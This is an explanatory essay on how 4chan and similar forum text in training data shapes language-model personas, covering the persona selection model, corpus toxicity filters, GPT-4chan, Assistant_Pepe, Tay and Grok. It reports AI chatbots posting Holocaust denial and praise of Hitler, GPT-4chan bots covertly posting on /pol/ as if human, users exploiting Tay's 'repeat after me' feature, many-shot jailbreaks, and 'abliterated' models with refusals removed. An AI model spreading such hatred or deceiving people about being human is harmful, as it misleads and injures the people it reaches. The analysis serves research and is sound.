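# How Transgressive Internet Subcultures in Training Data Shape the Characters of Language Models

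## Background: forum text in training corpora and characters in models

A large language model is a program that learns to write by predicting text, and most of the text it learns from comes from the public web. Some of that text comes from forums whose regulars prize rudeness, provocation and heavy irony. The best known is 4chan, an imageboard where mostly anonymous users post in short-lived threads that each open with a picture. Companies train these models further to make polite assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but users and researchers have still brought out characters that talk like forum trolls in some of these assistants. Developers therefore have to choose between filtering out the forum text, so that a model has less of it to imitate, and keeping it, so that a model can recognise a troll, a joke or a slur.

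### Why a text predictor has to model writers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model to give higher probability to the tokens that came next in the corpus, by minimising the average of −log P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). The first and longest stage of training is called pretraining. It produces a base model, which continues any text as the text's likely author would.

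Nothing in that objective mentions people, but the next word depends heavily on who is writing. Take a text that has reached the words "The new bus timetable is". A council press officer, a stranded commuter and a bored teenager would all go on differently. A predictor that lumps them together has to spread its probability over every continuation, and its predictions suffer. A predictor that has picked up from earlier sentences which sort of writer this is can do better. Good prediction therefore amounts to something like a weighted sum over kinds of writer, c:

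P(next | text) = Σ P(c | text) · P(next | text, c)

This sum describes what a network has to approximate to predict well, though nobody programs it into the network. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) takes its name for base models from this idea, and notes that a long backstory in the prompt can restrict a model to simulating roughly one person. In *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply the idea to forums, arguing that a model has to simulate the people in a thread, with their goals, styles and dispositions, to predict how it continues.

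A persona is a consistent character, with its own tone, values and habits, that a model can speak as. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona in terms of the data, as whatever persists across one speaker's documents. Someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona, as long as their values stay the same.

### The persona selection model

Post-training is the later training that turns a base model into an assistant. Developers give the model dialogues between a user and an "Assistant", and use example answers, or preferences and rewards, to make the Assistant's replies more helpful and less harmful. The model's resulting default character is called the assistant persona.

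Marks and colleagues hold that a model learns many characters in pretraining, drawn from real people, fictional characters and earlier AI systems, and that post-training mostly selects and refines one of them. They don't claim the idea as their own, since other researchers had discussed it since at least 2022. In their essay, they name the idea and collect the evidence for it.

Stated formally, *the persona selection model* is a claim about updating on evidence. Pretraining leaves a distribution over possible Assistants, some helpful, some rude, some manipulative. Each training example, a prompt x with an answer y, then shifts weight towards the characters who would have answered x with y:

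P(c | x, y) ∝ P(c) · P(y | x, c)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model initially assigns a 90% probability to a patient helper and 10% to a sarcastic joker. The helper gives deliberately bad advice in one answer out of a hundred, and the joker in one out of two. Training on one example of such advice would then raise the joker's probability from 10% to about 85%. Real training moves in the same direction, but in much smaller steps. Forum text affects P(c), the probability each character starts with. If pretraining had supplied no jokers, the model would have to learn that character from scratch.

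Post-training still produces a distribution, so a prompt can still shift it. Marks and colleagues use this to explain one kind of jailbreak. If a prompt is full of examples in which the Assistant complies with every harmful request, it is overwhelming evidence that this Assistant complies with everything. *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* puts more weight on how post-training takes away the base model's flexibility to adopt whatever personality the context implies. The two accounts are compatible if post-training greatly narrows the distribution without reducing it to a single personality. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* warns that if the assistant consists of fragments of many speakers, it has values that nobody chose and that come from whatever those fragments contained.

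Much of the evidence comes from a model's activations. An activation, written h, is the long list of numbers that a layer of the network computes for a token. Researchers work with activations in three main ways.

A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to estimate whether a concept is present from a weighted sum of a model's activations. If the probe works on new text, the concept can be read from the activations, though the model may not use it. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that emotion probes work as well on base models as on their instruction-tuned versions, which suggests that the information comes from pretraining.

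A feature is a direction in the activations that represents a recognisable concept. Researchers often find features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of directions. The autoencoders in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) use 64 of their 4,096 entries at a time. Marks and colleagues point out that an autoencoder trained on a base model usually still works on the model after post-training, as one would expect if post-training mostly reuses existing concepts.

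Activation steering adds a vector to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here v is the direction for some trait and α sets the strength, with a negative α weakening the trait. Anthropic's *persona vectors* are such directions for character traits. Steering tests whether a direction changes behaviour, whereas a probe shows only that information is present. Marks and colleagues cite a feature that is active on pretraining text in which people are being sarcastic and that also makes the Assistant sarcastic when researchers inject it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) followed several persona vectors through 17 checkpoints of an open model, OLMo-3 7B, and found that they appeared early in pretraining and stayed stable.

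It is unclear how much the persona selection model explains. Marks and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect, in which concepts carried over from pretraining may simply be the easiest ones for current methods to find. They also leave open whether the underlying network has goals apart from the persona's. At one extreme, it has goals of its own and the Assistant is a mask; at the other, it is a neutral simulator with no goals. One of their experiments seems to conflict with the neutral view. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message in which a coin flip would decide between a task the Assistant likes and one it dislikes. The model continued with the side that led to the liked task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time, although these were the user's words and not the Assistant's. Over many variants of the test, the base model typically stayed near even odds.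 So post-training changed more than how the model writes the Assistant's turns. The question of forum text depends only on a weaker claim, that characters learned in pretraining remain available after post-training, and the evidence for that is considerably better.

### What a troll's thread could teach

Christopher Poole launched 4chan in October 2003. It had 70 boards by January 2020, and most 4chan data in research comes from one of them, /pol/, short for "Politically Incorrect". In *Kek, Cucks, and God Emperor Trump*, Hine and colleagues (2016) describe /pol/ as to some extent a containment board, where distasteful talk can go on without disturbing the rest of the site. They found that many of its posters aligned with the alt-right, a far-right movement. Trolling and irony are much more widespread than alt-right views, and neither requires hateful content.

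An invented thread from a cooking board shows this. An anonymous poster uploads a photo of a saucepan and claims that rinsing rice is a myth spread by the sieve industry. The first reply warns that "sieve shills" will arrive any minute. The second is an earnest paragraph about surface starch. The third thanks the original poster for his courage and claims that nine years of eating unrinsed rice have improved the writer's night vision. The fourth responds to the paragraph about starch with "he actually fell for it". The thread disappears within days.

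All five posts carry the name "Anonymous", so the third reply could be the original poster applauding himself. If a persona is what persists across one speaker's documents, this text supplies almost none, because no reader can tell which posts share an author. A predictor can probably learn something closer to the voice of the board, a composite that many people adopt when they post there. That voice may be easier to learn than any single person's, since thousands of posters supply examples of it.

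The short life of threads adds a selection effect. Each new reply moves a thread to the top of the board's list, and each new thread pushes the one that has gone longest without a reply off the bottom. Posts that provoke an answer therefore keep their threads alive, and a corpus of such threads will contain more text surrounding provocations than surrounding remarks that nobody answered.

Slang matters for a different reason. A word like "shill" (someone who secretly promotes a product or cause for pay) is strong evidence of where a text comes from. A few such words can shift P(c | text) strongly towards the board's voice, and the model then produces the rest of that voice too. Trolling supplies many examples of speakers who deliberately give bad information and of helpful replies that are mocked. An assistant should presumably never behave like those speakers, but it will certainly encounter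 them.

Irony is the hardest of these to learn from. Poe's law is an internet adage based on a remark Nathan Poe made in a 2005 forum argument about creationism. It holds that without an explicit signal, such as a winking smiley, some readers will mistake a parody of an extreme view for the real thing. Language models face the same problem because training text has no labels for sincerity. If believers and parodists write the same words equally often, the best estimate of which group a post came from is how common each group is on that board. A model can therefore learn to continue an extreme post without a settled estimate of whether its author meant it, and can repeat a line that began as a joke without the context that showed it was one.

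The same thread also shows the best reason for keeping such material. To give a high probability to "he actually fell for it", a model has to represent that the opener was not serious and that whoever wrote the second reply missed this, which is roughly what it takes to recognise a troll.

### From the forum to the corpus

A general web crawl can catch only fragments of 4chan, because the site archives a thread once it drops off the board's list and deletes it within seven days. Most of the text has to come from third-party archives or from researchers who save threads before the site deletes them.

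*Raiders of the Lost Kek* (Papasavva, Zannettou and colleagues, 2020) describes what was, at its release, the largest public collection of 4chan posts. It contains 134,529,233 posts in 3,397,911 threads from /pol/, gathered between 29 June 2016 and 1 November 2019, with gaps totalling about three weeks. Papasavva and colleagues checked the list of live threads every five minutes and downloaded each thread as soon as it went inactive. Yannic Kilcher later used this dataset to train GPT-4chan.

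The dataset supports much of the description above. Only about a million posts, well under 1% of the total, carry a tripcode, a short string that the site derives from a password and that gives a poster a lasting identity. Posters can also replace their country's flag with a joke or political "troll flag", and the most used was a Nazi flag, on 1.2 million posts. This is a clear case of Poe's law, since the flag alone doesn't show whether a poster was joking or sincere. About 27% of posts came with an image, but the dataset leaves the images out, so a text model trained on it gets many replies to jokes without the images the jokes depended on.

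Papasavva and colleagues also added toxicity scores to the posts. A toxicity score is a classifier's estimate, usually from Google's Perspective API, of how likely people are to find a text rude or hateful. Scores run from 0 to 1, and researchers commonly call a text toxic at 0.5 or above. On /pol/, 37% of posts scored above 0.5 for toxicity, and 27% did so on a stricter measure that is less sensitive to friendly swearing.

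More than 60% of posts on /pol/, a board notorious for hatred, fall below the toxicity threshold. This must be partly because much of the talk is banal, and probably also because the classifier misses some toxic posts. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) note in *RealToxicityPrompts* that such detectors rely heavily on swearwords and slurs. They overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority identity and of text in African American English, and they can miss subtler bias. /pol/ has plenty of coded language, such as triple brackets around words as an antisemitic signal, which a classifier that looks for rude words is likely to miss.

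Gehman and colleagues also traced a less direct route into training data, through Reddit, a site of user-run communities called subreddits. OpenAI built the corpus for GPT-2, its 2019 model, from web pages that Reddit users linked to. OpenWebText, an open replica, contains about 8 million documents linked in posts with a popularity score of at least 3. The researchers matched these documents to the subreddits where the links appeared. At least 212,000 documents, which they put at 3% of the replica, were linked from subreddits that Reddit had banned or quarantined (restricted to users who opt in). GPT-2's own corpus has no record of which subreddits linked to its documents, but it overlaps with the replica, so the researchers could show that GPT-2 had trained on at least 40,000 documents linked from the quarantined r/The_Donald and at least 4,000 from the banned r/WhiteRights.

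These are pages that the communities shared, many of them news articles, rather than the communities' own posts. The figures are therefore more a measure of what forum members read than of how they talked, and they are also lower bounds. By toxicity score, 2.1% of the replica and 4.3% of OpenAI's corpus counted as toxic, even though OpenAI had blocked a list of offensive subreddits.

Small shares like these can still matter, because the mix of training text strongly affects output. When Gehman and colleagues continued GPT-2's pretraining on non-toxic documents, the chance of at least one toxic result in 25 unprompted samples fell from 33% to 9%. With toxic documents, it rose to 93%. GPT-2 is a base model with no post-training, though, so the experiment doesn't show how much of this effect would carry over to an assistant.

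### What open corpora keep and drop

Developers of recent open corpora start from far larger crawls and filter them much more heavily, though rarely with forum culture in mind. The pipeline in *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, begins with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A blocklist of spam and adult addresses, and rules on length, symbols, repetition and language, reduce these to 38.8 billion. The developers then remove duplicates and sort the rest into 24 topics and 20 grades of quality. They favour science and software, repeat the best pages several times and drop the worst.

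The steps described in the main text don't include a toxicity classifier, but the quality classifier may incidentally filter out some toxic text. Its examples of good text are mostly conversations with AI assistants and plain-language explanations. Imageboard posts are written very differently, so they probably score badly, but because they are disjointed rather than because they are cruel, and a hateful essay might score fairly well if it is fluent.

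Reddit material appears again in a later, shorter training stage, where question-and-answer items made from Reddit text supply 5.9 billion of the 100 billion tokens. Converting the text into questions and answers preserves the information but presumably removes most of the original voice.

*Apertus* (2025), the report on a multilingual model from Switzerland, describes a filter that removes text specifically for being toxic. The developers trained a toxicity classifier for each of nine languages and removed the 5% of documents with the highest scores in each. Because the share is fixed, a document's removal depends on how its score ranks within its language rather than on the score itself. They exempted code, mathematics and two collections already selected for educational value, one of which supplied the general English web text for the first stage of training. They also removed sites that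 had opted out of AI crawling as of January 2025, which eliminated about 8% of English tokens, so a forum can be excluded from a corpus for reasons unrelated to toxicity.

The 2026 corpora vary just as much:

- *FLUX* (2026) blocks listed domains and then web addresses that contain listed words. In a sample from one crawl, the domain list removed 0.26% of tokens and the word lists another 0.08%.
- *From Data to Device* (2026), which describes a German corpus, combines a blocklist of sites with a word list for profanity.
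- *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) takes documents with a toxicity score above 3, on its own scale, out of its Portuguese training set but publishes them as a separate subset for research. They come to roughly 2 billion of 320 billion tokens.

The Portuguese arrangement is the closest of these to a compromise, although it keeps the material for researchers, not for the model. Filters also have drawbacks, such as removing harmless text by minority writers.

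### Toxicity is not persona

All of these filters act on documents. Toxicity is a property of a document or a sentence in it, while a persona is a property of a speaker, so toxic text can easily come from a speaker with a good character, and harmless-looking text from one with a bad character. A kind friend who swears with delight at good news may score high on toxicity, while a courteous adviser who steers a customer into ruin scores close to zero. A historian who quotes a racist pamphlet to condemn it produces a toxic paragraph without having a toxic persona.

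The measurements differ accordingly. A toxicity score needs only one text. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) measures a persona p by scoring how strongly an answer y to a situation x expresses it, from 0 to 1, and then averaging over the answers that the model would give:

E_p = E_y [ s_p(x, y) ]

Identifying a persona requires averaging a model's answers across many situations, because a single nasty answer might be an accident of sampling. The same work distinguishes a persona, such as a tendency to answer rudely, from a prompt that asks for it.

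The rice thread contains no slurs or threats and almost no rude words, so every post in it would probably pass a toxicity filter. But at least two of the posters are trolls, and a model trained on the thread could learn from their example. If an experiment reports only a fall in toxicity scores, we therefore can't tell whether the model's character has changed or only its vocabulary.

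## Models fine-tuned on 4chan: GPT-4chan and its successors

In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, a machine learning researcher who explains AI papers on YouTube, released GPT-4chan, a language model that wrote like a regular on /pol/. Forum text is normally a small part of a model's training data, but GPT-4chan's last stage of training used nothing else, so the case gives some idea of what such text does when it isn't mixed with other data. Kilcher claimed that it had made the model more truthful, and a hobbyist has since claimed that 4chan data made other models more intelligent. If either were right, a developer who filtered the text out would give up some truthfulness or intelligence, as well as the model's ability to recognise trolls.

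### One pass over /pol/

Kilcher started from GPT-J 6B, an open base model with six billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). He fine-tuned it, meaning that he trained it further on a smaller, chosen dataset. According to ykilcher's *GPT-4chan*, the model card he published under his username, he trained it for one epoch (a single pass) on the /pol/ posts that Papasavva and colleagues had collected, following the usual guide for fine-tuning GPT-J. This trained the model only to predict the next token of a /pol/ thread, with no reward for being offensive.

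According to The Next Web's *AI chatbot trained on 4chan pol automates bigotry at scale*, Kilcher also built the board's thread structure into the system. In samples users shared, the model writes whole exchanges in which each post has its own number and includes the number of the post it answers.

Kilcher thought the model had captured the board's "offensiveness, nihilism, trolling, and deep distrust of any information whatsoever". Most of the people who tried it after his Reddit announcement, *This is the worst AI ever*, seem to have agreed. One typed "hi" and got a rant about immigrants and Black Americans, and another typed "hello" and got a post in the voice of a self-described white nationalist. But someone who typed "The meaning of life" got an upbeat paragraph about finding happiness and changing one's outlook, and wondered if the model had broken. Another user pointed out that the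 model was still GPT-J underneath.

The weighted sum over kinds of writer explains both results fairly well. A greeting gives almost no information about who is writing, so the continuation depends mainly on how probable each kind of writer was before the prompt, and fine-tuning had shifted most of that probability to the board. "The meaning of life" is much more typical of a self-help page, and was apparently enough to make the model continue as a kind of writer GPT-J had learned earlier. People shared these samples because they were striking, so they don't show how often each result occurs. They suggest that fine-tuning changed the model's default writer without erasing the others. But GPT-J had no assistant persona, so we can't learn from GPT-4chan whether training on the same text would displace one.

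### Ten bots and the missing pictures

Kilcher then let the model post on /pol/. The first bot appeared under the flag of the Seychelles and wrote thousands of messages. After 48 hours, many users had worked out that it was a bot, and he turned it off. Most of them hadn't noticed that nine more bots had been running for the previous 24 hours. Together the bots posted about 15,000 times in those 24 hours, more than 10% of all posts on the board. Kilcher made some changes and ran the bots for another day, bringing the total to over 30,000 posts in 7,000 threads.

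*‘This breaches every principle of human research ethics’* (Mellor, 2022) describes how users opened threads to work out who the Seychelles poster was. Some suspected a government agent or a team. The best clue was the poster's many blank replies. 4chan users who post without text usually attach a picture. The /pol/ dataset leaves pictures out, so the model had seen many posts that looked empty and had learned to write empty posts.

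This is easy to overrate. In the LessWrong discussion *AI Trained on 4Chan Becomes ‘Hate Speech Machine’*, one commenter noted that most 4chan posts are short and need little long-range coherence, and that the board's normal level of craziness can hide a model's oddities. Still, the bots gave themselves away by how much they posted and by their blank replies, not by their tone, which the regulars of /pol/ apparently found convincing.

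Users had less reason to believe in the person behind the posts. Kilcher later told a reporter that they had wondered why someone from the Seychelles kept making "somewhat incoherent statements about themselves". A model trained on anonymous posts would probably make such statements if it learned the board's voice rather than any one poster's.

### What the critics objected to

On 3 June 2022, Kilcher published a video about the experiment, a website for trying the model, and a downloadable copy on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. Lauren Oakden-Rayner, an AI safety researcher at the University of Adelaide, objected that he had experimented on people without their knowledge or consent, on a forum with many underage users. Roman Ring, a research engineer at DeepMind, argued that the bots had reinforced the board's echo chamber and could have pushed somebody over the edge.

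Hugging Face restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, called the posting experiment "pretty bad and inappropriate", although he saw some research value in finding out how such a model would behave. According to Andrey Kurenkov's essay in The Gradient (2022), people had downloaded the model more than 1,400 times by then, and several had put copies elsewhere. Kilcher had contacted Hugging Face before the release, but the company's feature for restricting access wasn't ready.

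Kilcher replied that nobody had named a concrete instance of harm, or even a likely one that GPT-2, GPT-J or a simple text-matching rule couldn't also cause. Kurenkov found this close to absurd, comparing it to giving away a malware kit and pointing out a few days later that nobody had shown any damage. A few days without a documented victim is very weak evidence that the model is harmless, since someone hurt by an anonymous post can't easily trace it to a model. Kilcher's point about other tools is harder to dismiss, because GPT-J and the dataset were already public and anyone with some skill could have combined them. But many people who would misuse GPT-4chan lack that skill, and the release gave them a finished model.

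*Automated Trolling* (Vee, 2022) describes a public statement against the deployment that Percy Liang, a Stanford researcher, issued on 21 June. By 5 July, 360 people had signed it. Liang wrote that there are "legitimate and scientifically valuable reasons" to train a model on toxic text, but that the deployment of GPT-4chan lacked them. Oakden-Rayner also saw nothing wrong with building a model from 4chan and testing how it behaves. These critics objected to Kilcher deploying the model on people and giving it away, so the episode offers little guidance on whether a developer should keep forum text in a corpus.

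### Why the truthfulness score went up

Kilcher also ran a standard set of tests on GPT-4chan, and said in the video that fine-tuning on 4chan "officially, definitively, and measurably" makes a model more truthful. In the model card, he reports that GPT-4chan significantly outperforms both GPT-J and GPT-3, OpenAI's much larger 2020 model, on the TruthfulQA test. This result is odd because the board is full of conspiracy theories, but the test's design explains most of it.

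Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote the 817 questions in *TruthfulQA* to catch what they call imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are likely in its training text. Some people get these questions wrong because of a common misconception or superstition. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. A 6.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 answered that the mirror would shatter into a million pieces, while the 175-billion-parameter version answered that you would have seven years of bad luck.

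The larger model does worse on TruthfulQA because it has learned more of what people write, including superstitions. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern across several families of models. The largest model in the family that includes GPT-J was 17% less truthful than one 60 times smaller. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with almost the same wording, so the wording probably wasn't the problem. A model can therefore improve on TruthfulQA by getting worse at remembering popular beliefs.

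GPT-4chan's score was 0.225, on a multiple-choice version in which the model has to pick the one true answer from a short list. One of the test's authors pointed out in the LessWrong discussion that random guessing gets 0.226. Over 817 questions, that is about 184 correct answers for GPT-4chan and 185 for a guesser. A newer model from Anthropic scored 0.31 at the time. (Another commenter compared GPT-4chan's score with about 0.37 for a small GPT-3, but that figure is so far above chance that it probably comes from the part of the test where models write their own answers.)

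GPT-4chan's chance-level score was an improvement because the models Kilcher compared it with scored below chance. A model that tends to choose the popular myth in each list of answers will pick the true answer less often than random guessing would. Anything that weakens this tendency moves the score up towards chance, whether or not the model has learned anything true. In The Gradient, Kurenkov argues that this is most likely what happened, and that fine-tuning GPT-J on random strings would have raised the score even more. The gain may also be small relative to the noise. The model card uses a lenient threshold, counting a difference as significant if it exceeds the standard errors, and a score near 0.225 on 817 questions has a standard error of about 0.015.

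GPT-4chan also did better when it had to write its own answers. Chance level can't explain that, but the definition of truthfulness might. Lin and colleagues count an answer as truthful if it avoids asserting anything false, which includes "No comment" and true but irrelevant remarks. A model that answered "No comment" to everything would get a perfect score, and a poster who insults the questioner or changes the subject could also do well. Lin and colleagues therefore also measure whether answers are informative. The best GPT-3 setup gave 58% true answers but only 21% that were both true and informative, compared with 94% and 87% for a human. Kurenkov adds that the usual automatic judge for these answers is a fine-tuned GPT-3, which may score text in the style of /pol/ incorrectly.

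Another possibility is that GPT-4chan picked up the board's distrust of everything. People who sneer at received wisdom presumably repeat it less often, so a model trained on their posts might be less likely to say that breaking a mirror brings bad luck. If so, GPT-4chan should have improved on superstitions and proverbs and got worse on conspiracy theories, which are only one of the test's 38 categories. Scores by category would help to check this, as would fine-tuning a second copy of GPT-J on the same amount of ordinary text. Forgetting seems the more likely explanation, because the multiple-choice score was at chance.

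Kilcher himself suggested that the result might reflect badly on the benchmark. Vee considers this a legitimate contribution to research, and questioning the benchmark is probably the best use of the result. The result is a very weak reason to keep 4chan in a training corpus.

### Using the troll as a detector

A better reason appears in a single sentence of Kilcher's model card. He suggests that GPT-4chan could help to detect toxic text, and describes early results as promising. The method is to compare how likely a piece of text x is under GPT-4chan with how likely it is under GPT-J, and it needs no labelled examples of toxicity. One natural way to write the score is:

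s(x) = log P(x | GPT-4chan) − log P(x | GPT-J)

Each log-likelihood is the sum of the log-probabilities of the text's tokens. Both models split text into tokens the same way, so the two sums are directly comparable. A positive score means training on /pol/ raised the probability the model assigns to the text.

Take two remarks that would fit in the thread about rinsing rice, with invented log-likelihoods:

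| Text | GPT-J | GPT-4chan | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Rinse the rice until the water runs clear." | −20 | −26 | −6 |
| "Right on schedule, another sieve shill." | −45 | −33 | +12 |

GPT-4chan alone would be a poor detector. It gives the cooking advice a higher log-likelihood than the sneer (−26 against −33) because the advice uses common words in a common order. Subtracting GPT-J's log-likelihood removes most of that effect. The sneer is e¹², or about 160,000, times as likely under GPT-4chan as under GPT-J, while the advice is about 400 times less likely.

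The score can also be combined with a base rate. Suppose that one comment in 10,000 on some website is in the style of /pol/ and the rest are like GPT-J's training text. Before we read the sneer, the odds that it is in the /pol/ style are 1 to 9,999. Multiplying by 160,000 gives odds of about 16 to 1 in favour. Real models match their sources imperfectly, so the true odds would be less extreme.

But the sneer about sieves is harmless. The score measures resemblance to /pol/, which is related to toxicity but not the same. Kilcher warns in the model card that the political topics of 2016 to 2019 are overrepresented in the data, so a sober sentence about an election in those years might well get a high score. The method would probably give a low score to a cruel letter in formal English, though it should be good at detecting coded language such as the triple brackets.

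A developer could train a small separate model on forum text, use it to screen documents or replies, and leave the text out of the assistant's own corpus. This detector would never have to generate conversation. Researchers had already built generators of hate speech to produce training examples for classifiers, and Kurenkov notes that none of the projects he lists released a model trained for that purpose. The option of using a separate detector weakens the case for training the assistant on the text, although it wouldn't help the assistant understand a joke in a user's message.

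### 4chan without /pol/

GPT-4chan was fine-tuned on a single, unusually political board, /pol/, so its behaviour mixes 4chan's manners with that board's views. A hobbyist known as v2ray later partly separated the two by training models on posts, mostly from 2023, that excluded /pol/. *GPT4chan Series Release* describes an 8-billion-parameter model built on the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 and a 24-billion-parameter model built on the base version of Mistral Small.

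v2ray had noticed that there were no serious 4chan fine-tunes for a long time after GPT-4chan, and considers the site a good source of coherent replies and nice topics. The announcement also mentions that it's fun to get instant answers from an imitation 4chan without having to visit the real one. It makes no claims about truthfulness or intelligence. v2ray does advise people to moderate the output before posting it anywhere, so leaving out /pol/ evidently didn't make the models polite.

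Someone else then combined v2ray's dataset with UltraChat, a collection of dialogues between users and an assistant. The page for the resulting model, *GPT4chan 8B sft ultrachat*, includes an example in which a user asks the model to continue a number sequence with board slang scattered through it. The output quotes the request line by line, as 4chan users do with each other's posts, then gets stuck repeating questions about what it is supposed to mean. So the model wrote in the board's style even in the assistant's turn and after training on assistant dialogues. However, the slang in the request was a strong cue for that style, and a single example can't show how the model would answer a question without slang.

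### Assistant_Pepe and the claim of higher intelligence

The strongest recent claims for 4chan data come from a hobbyist called SicariusSicariiStuff. The hobbyist's Assistant_Pepe models, named after a cartoon frog popular on 4chan, are meant to combine helpfulness with "shitposting" (posting deliberately silly or provocative messages) and to be less positive than a normal assistant. The 8B version appeared on 14 January 2026, according to *Assistant_Pepe_8B* (2026), a page by Featherless, a company that hosts open models. A 70B version followed in March, and there is also a 32B version.

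The news site AI-Radar summarises the claim that the 8B model, after training on an extended dataset derived from 4chan, outperformed the Nvidia model it was based on and changed in measured political alignment. *Assistant_Pepe_70B* (SicariusSicariiStuff, 2026) gives the larger model's results on the UGI (Uncensored General Intelligence) leaderboard, which rates models on what they know about contentious subjects and whether they will tell the user. The model scored 35.25 on NatInt, which its maker treats as a measure of raw intelligence. Meta's own assistants of the same size, Llama 3.3 and Llama 3.1, scored 31.37 and 30.87, and Mistral Large scored 36.21. The maker also reports that the model ranked first among 70B models on the overall UGI score, and takes the results as support for earlier speculation about the value of 4chan data.

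A gain of about four points over Meta's models may well be real, but its cause is hard to determine because the 4chan data wasn't the only thing that changed. The 8B model started from an "abliterated" version of Nvidia's model, meaning someone had edited its weights to remove its tendency to refuse requests. If the comparison was with Nvidia's original, that edit could have caused some or all of the improvement.

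*Impish_LLAMA_4B Abliterated*, also by SicariusSicariiStuff, compares a small model with an abliterated copy, one whose refusals have been removed. The copy scored higher for intelligence on UGI, and its measured political ideology shifted significantly, even though its output probabilities had barely changed. Removing refusals was enough to produce both effects, which is good evidence that it could also have produced them in the 8B Assistant_Pepe, where the same maker reported them.

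A willingness to answer could look like intelligence. Suppose one model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions but declines to answer a fifth of them, while another knows only 55 but always answers. If the first model is equally likely to refuse whether or not it knows the answer, it scores 48 and the second scores 55. Assistant_Pepe_70B's maker rates it 9.5 out of 10, where 10 is completely uncensored. It is unclear how much this affects its NatInt score, but it must help its overall ranking a great deal, since willingness is part of what UGI measures.

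The maker also points to two trick questions. One asks how a man without limbs washes his hands, and the other whether someone should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away to wash his car. Assistant_Pepe_70B got both right on the first try, without similar questions in its training data. But the maker had trained several competing variants and released this one partly because it was good at lateral thinking, so some of its success could come from selecting a variant that got lucky. The 32B model was trained on the same data and never gets both right. SicariusSicariiStuff, in *Assistant_Pepe_32B* (2026), describes it as clearly less smart than the 70B and, in some respects such as coding, perhaps less smart than the 8B. If the 4chan data were the main cause of the 70B's success, one would expect it to help more consistently. However, the 32B model started from Alibaba's Qwen, which the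 maker found very hard to train on anything creative.

A fair test would take one starting model, remove its refusals, and fine-tune several copies the same way, half of them on 4chan and half on the same amount of text from a more ordinary forum. Without that comparison, the scores support only the claim that a model can learn to talk like 4chan and still do well on a general leaderboard.

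## Tay and Grok: public chatbots that took up trolling

Kilcher meant GPT-4chan to write like a troll. Two better-known chatbots did so without their developers intending it: Tay, which Microsoft launched in March 2016, and Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, in July 2025. Both posted on the same social network, Twitter, which Musk had renamed X by the time of the Grok incident, and both posted praise of Hitler before their developers switched them off. Cleaning up a training corpus can prevent this only to the extent that the corpus caused it, and a public chatbot can take up a trolling character by at least four routes:

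- Pretraining: the model learned the character from its corpus.
- Learning from users: the developer feeds conversations back into the system, so what some users teach it comes out in replies to others.
- The system prompt: the developer's standing instructions, which the model receives before every conversation, call for the character.
- Context: other text in the model's input, such as earlier posts in a thread or web search results, contains the character's words, and the model carries on in the same way.

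The routes can combine. For instance, developers can use a system prompt to instruct a model to match the tone of the posts in its context, and this seems to have mattered a great deal for Grok.

### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on 23 March 2016 as a chatbot that talked like a 19-year-old American girl. In Reason magazine, Walker (2016) describes a developer proudly explaining that Tay would get smarter the more people talked to it. Tay posted more than 96,000 tweets in about 16 hours, denying the Holocaust in some and praising Hitler in others, before Microsoft took it offline. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put it back online during a test. Tay posted about smoking cannabis in front of the police, then got stuck in a loop.

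In much of the abuse, users wrote "repeat after me" and Tay posted whatever came next. Walker blames "channer types" (imageboard regulars) for encouraging Tay to post the most offensive things they could think of. Statt, in *Microsoft apologizes for 'offensive and hurtful tweets' from its AI bot*, reports that people generally believed a notorious 4chan board was behind the attack.

Microsoft's explanation changed within days. In its first statement, quoted in Fortune (2016), the company described the bad replies as a side effect of learning: "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate." Peter Lee, its head of research, then apologised and blamed a "coordinated attack by a subset of people", according to the BBC's *Tay*. Microsoft said in the apology, relayed by Hobson, that it had stress-tested Tay and prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about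 this one. Lee didn't explain the vulnerability in detail.

The flyingpenguin blog post *Repeat After Me* argues that Tay's offensive tweets came from its repeating function, a flaw Microsoft had built in, and that Tay hadn't learned anything from its attackers. If so, Tay was copying text that a user had just put in its context, which it could have done without any trolling in its training data. The Verge searched Tay's tweets and reported, in an article carried by Zeus News, that many of the nastiest were copies of this kind.

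But some weren't. In an otherwise unremarkable conversation, a user asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, and Tay replied that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler, "the inventor of atheism". The flyingpenguin post dismisses this as one of a couple of illogical sequences in almost 100,000 tweets, and it does read more like scrambled text than a settled character. When asked directly whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered that it was made up, which is harder to dismiss. Tay could have picked that up from other users during the day or from its original data. Microsoft's logs might show whether the same question got a different answer in Tay's first hour, but outsiders can't check them.

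New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* describes Tay's original data as anonymised public data plus material by professional comedians, and Hobson relays Microsoft's description of the public text as cleaned and filtered. Tay went wrong despite that filtering, as one would expect if most of the trouble arose after launch. Microsoft's similar chatbot in China, Xiaoice, had held more than 40 million conversations apparently without a major incident. This also suggests that the users made the difference, although China's heavy censorship makes it a poor comparison.

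### Grok in July 2025

When X users tag @grok in a post, Grok replies publicly, with the surrounding thread in its context. On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. On 8 July, Grok posted that Hitler was the right person to deal with supposed hatred of white people, hinted that people with Jewish surnames were behind such hatred, and called itself "MechaHitler", after an enemy in the 1992 video game Wolfenstein 3D.

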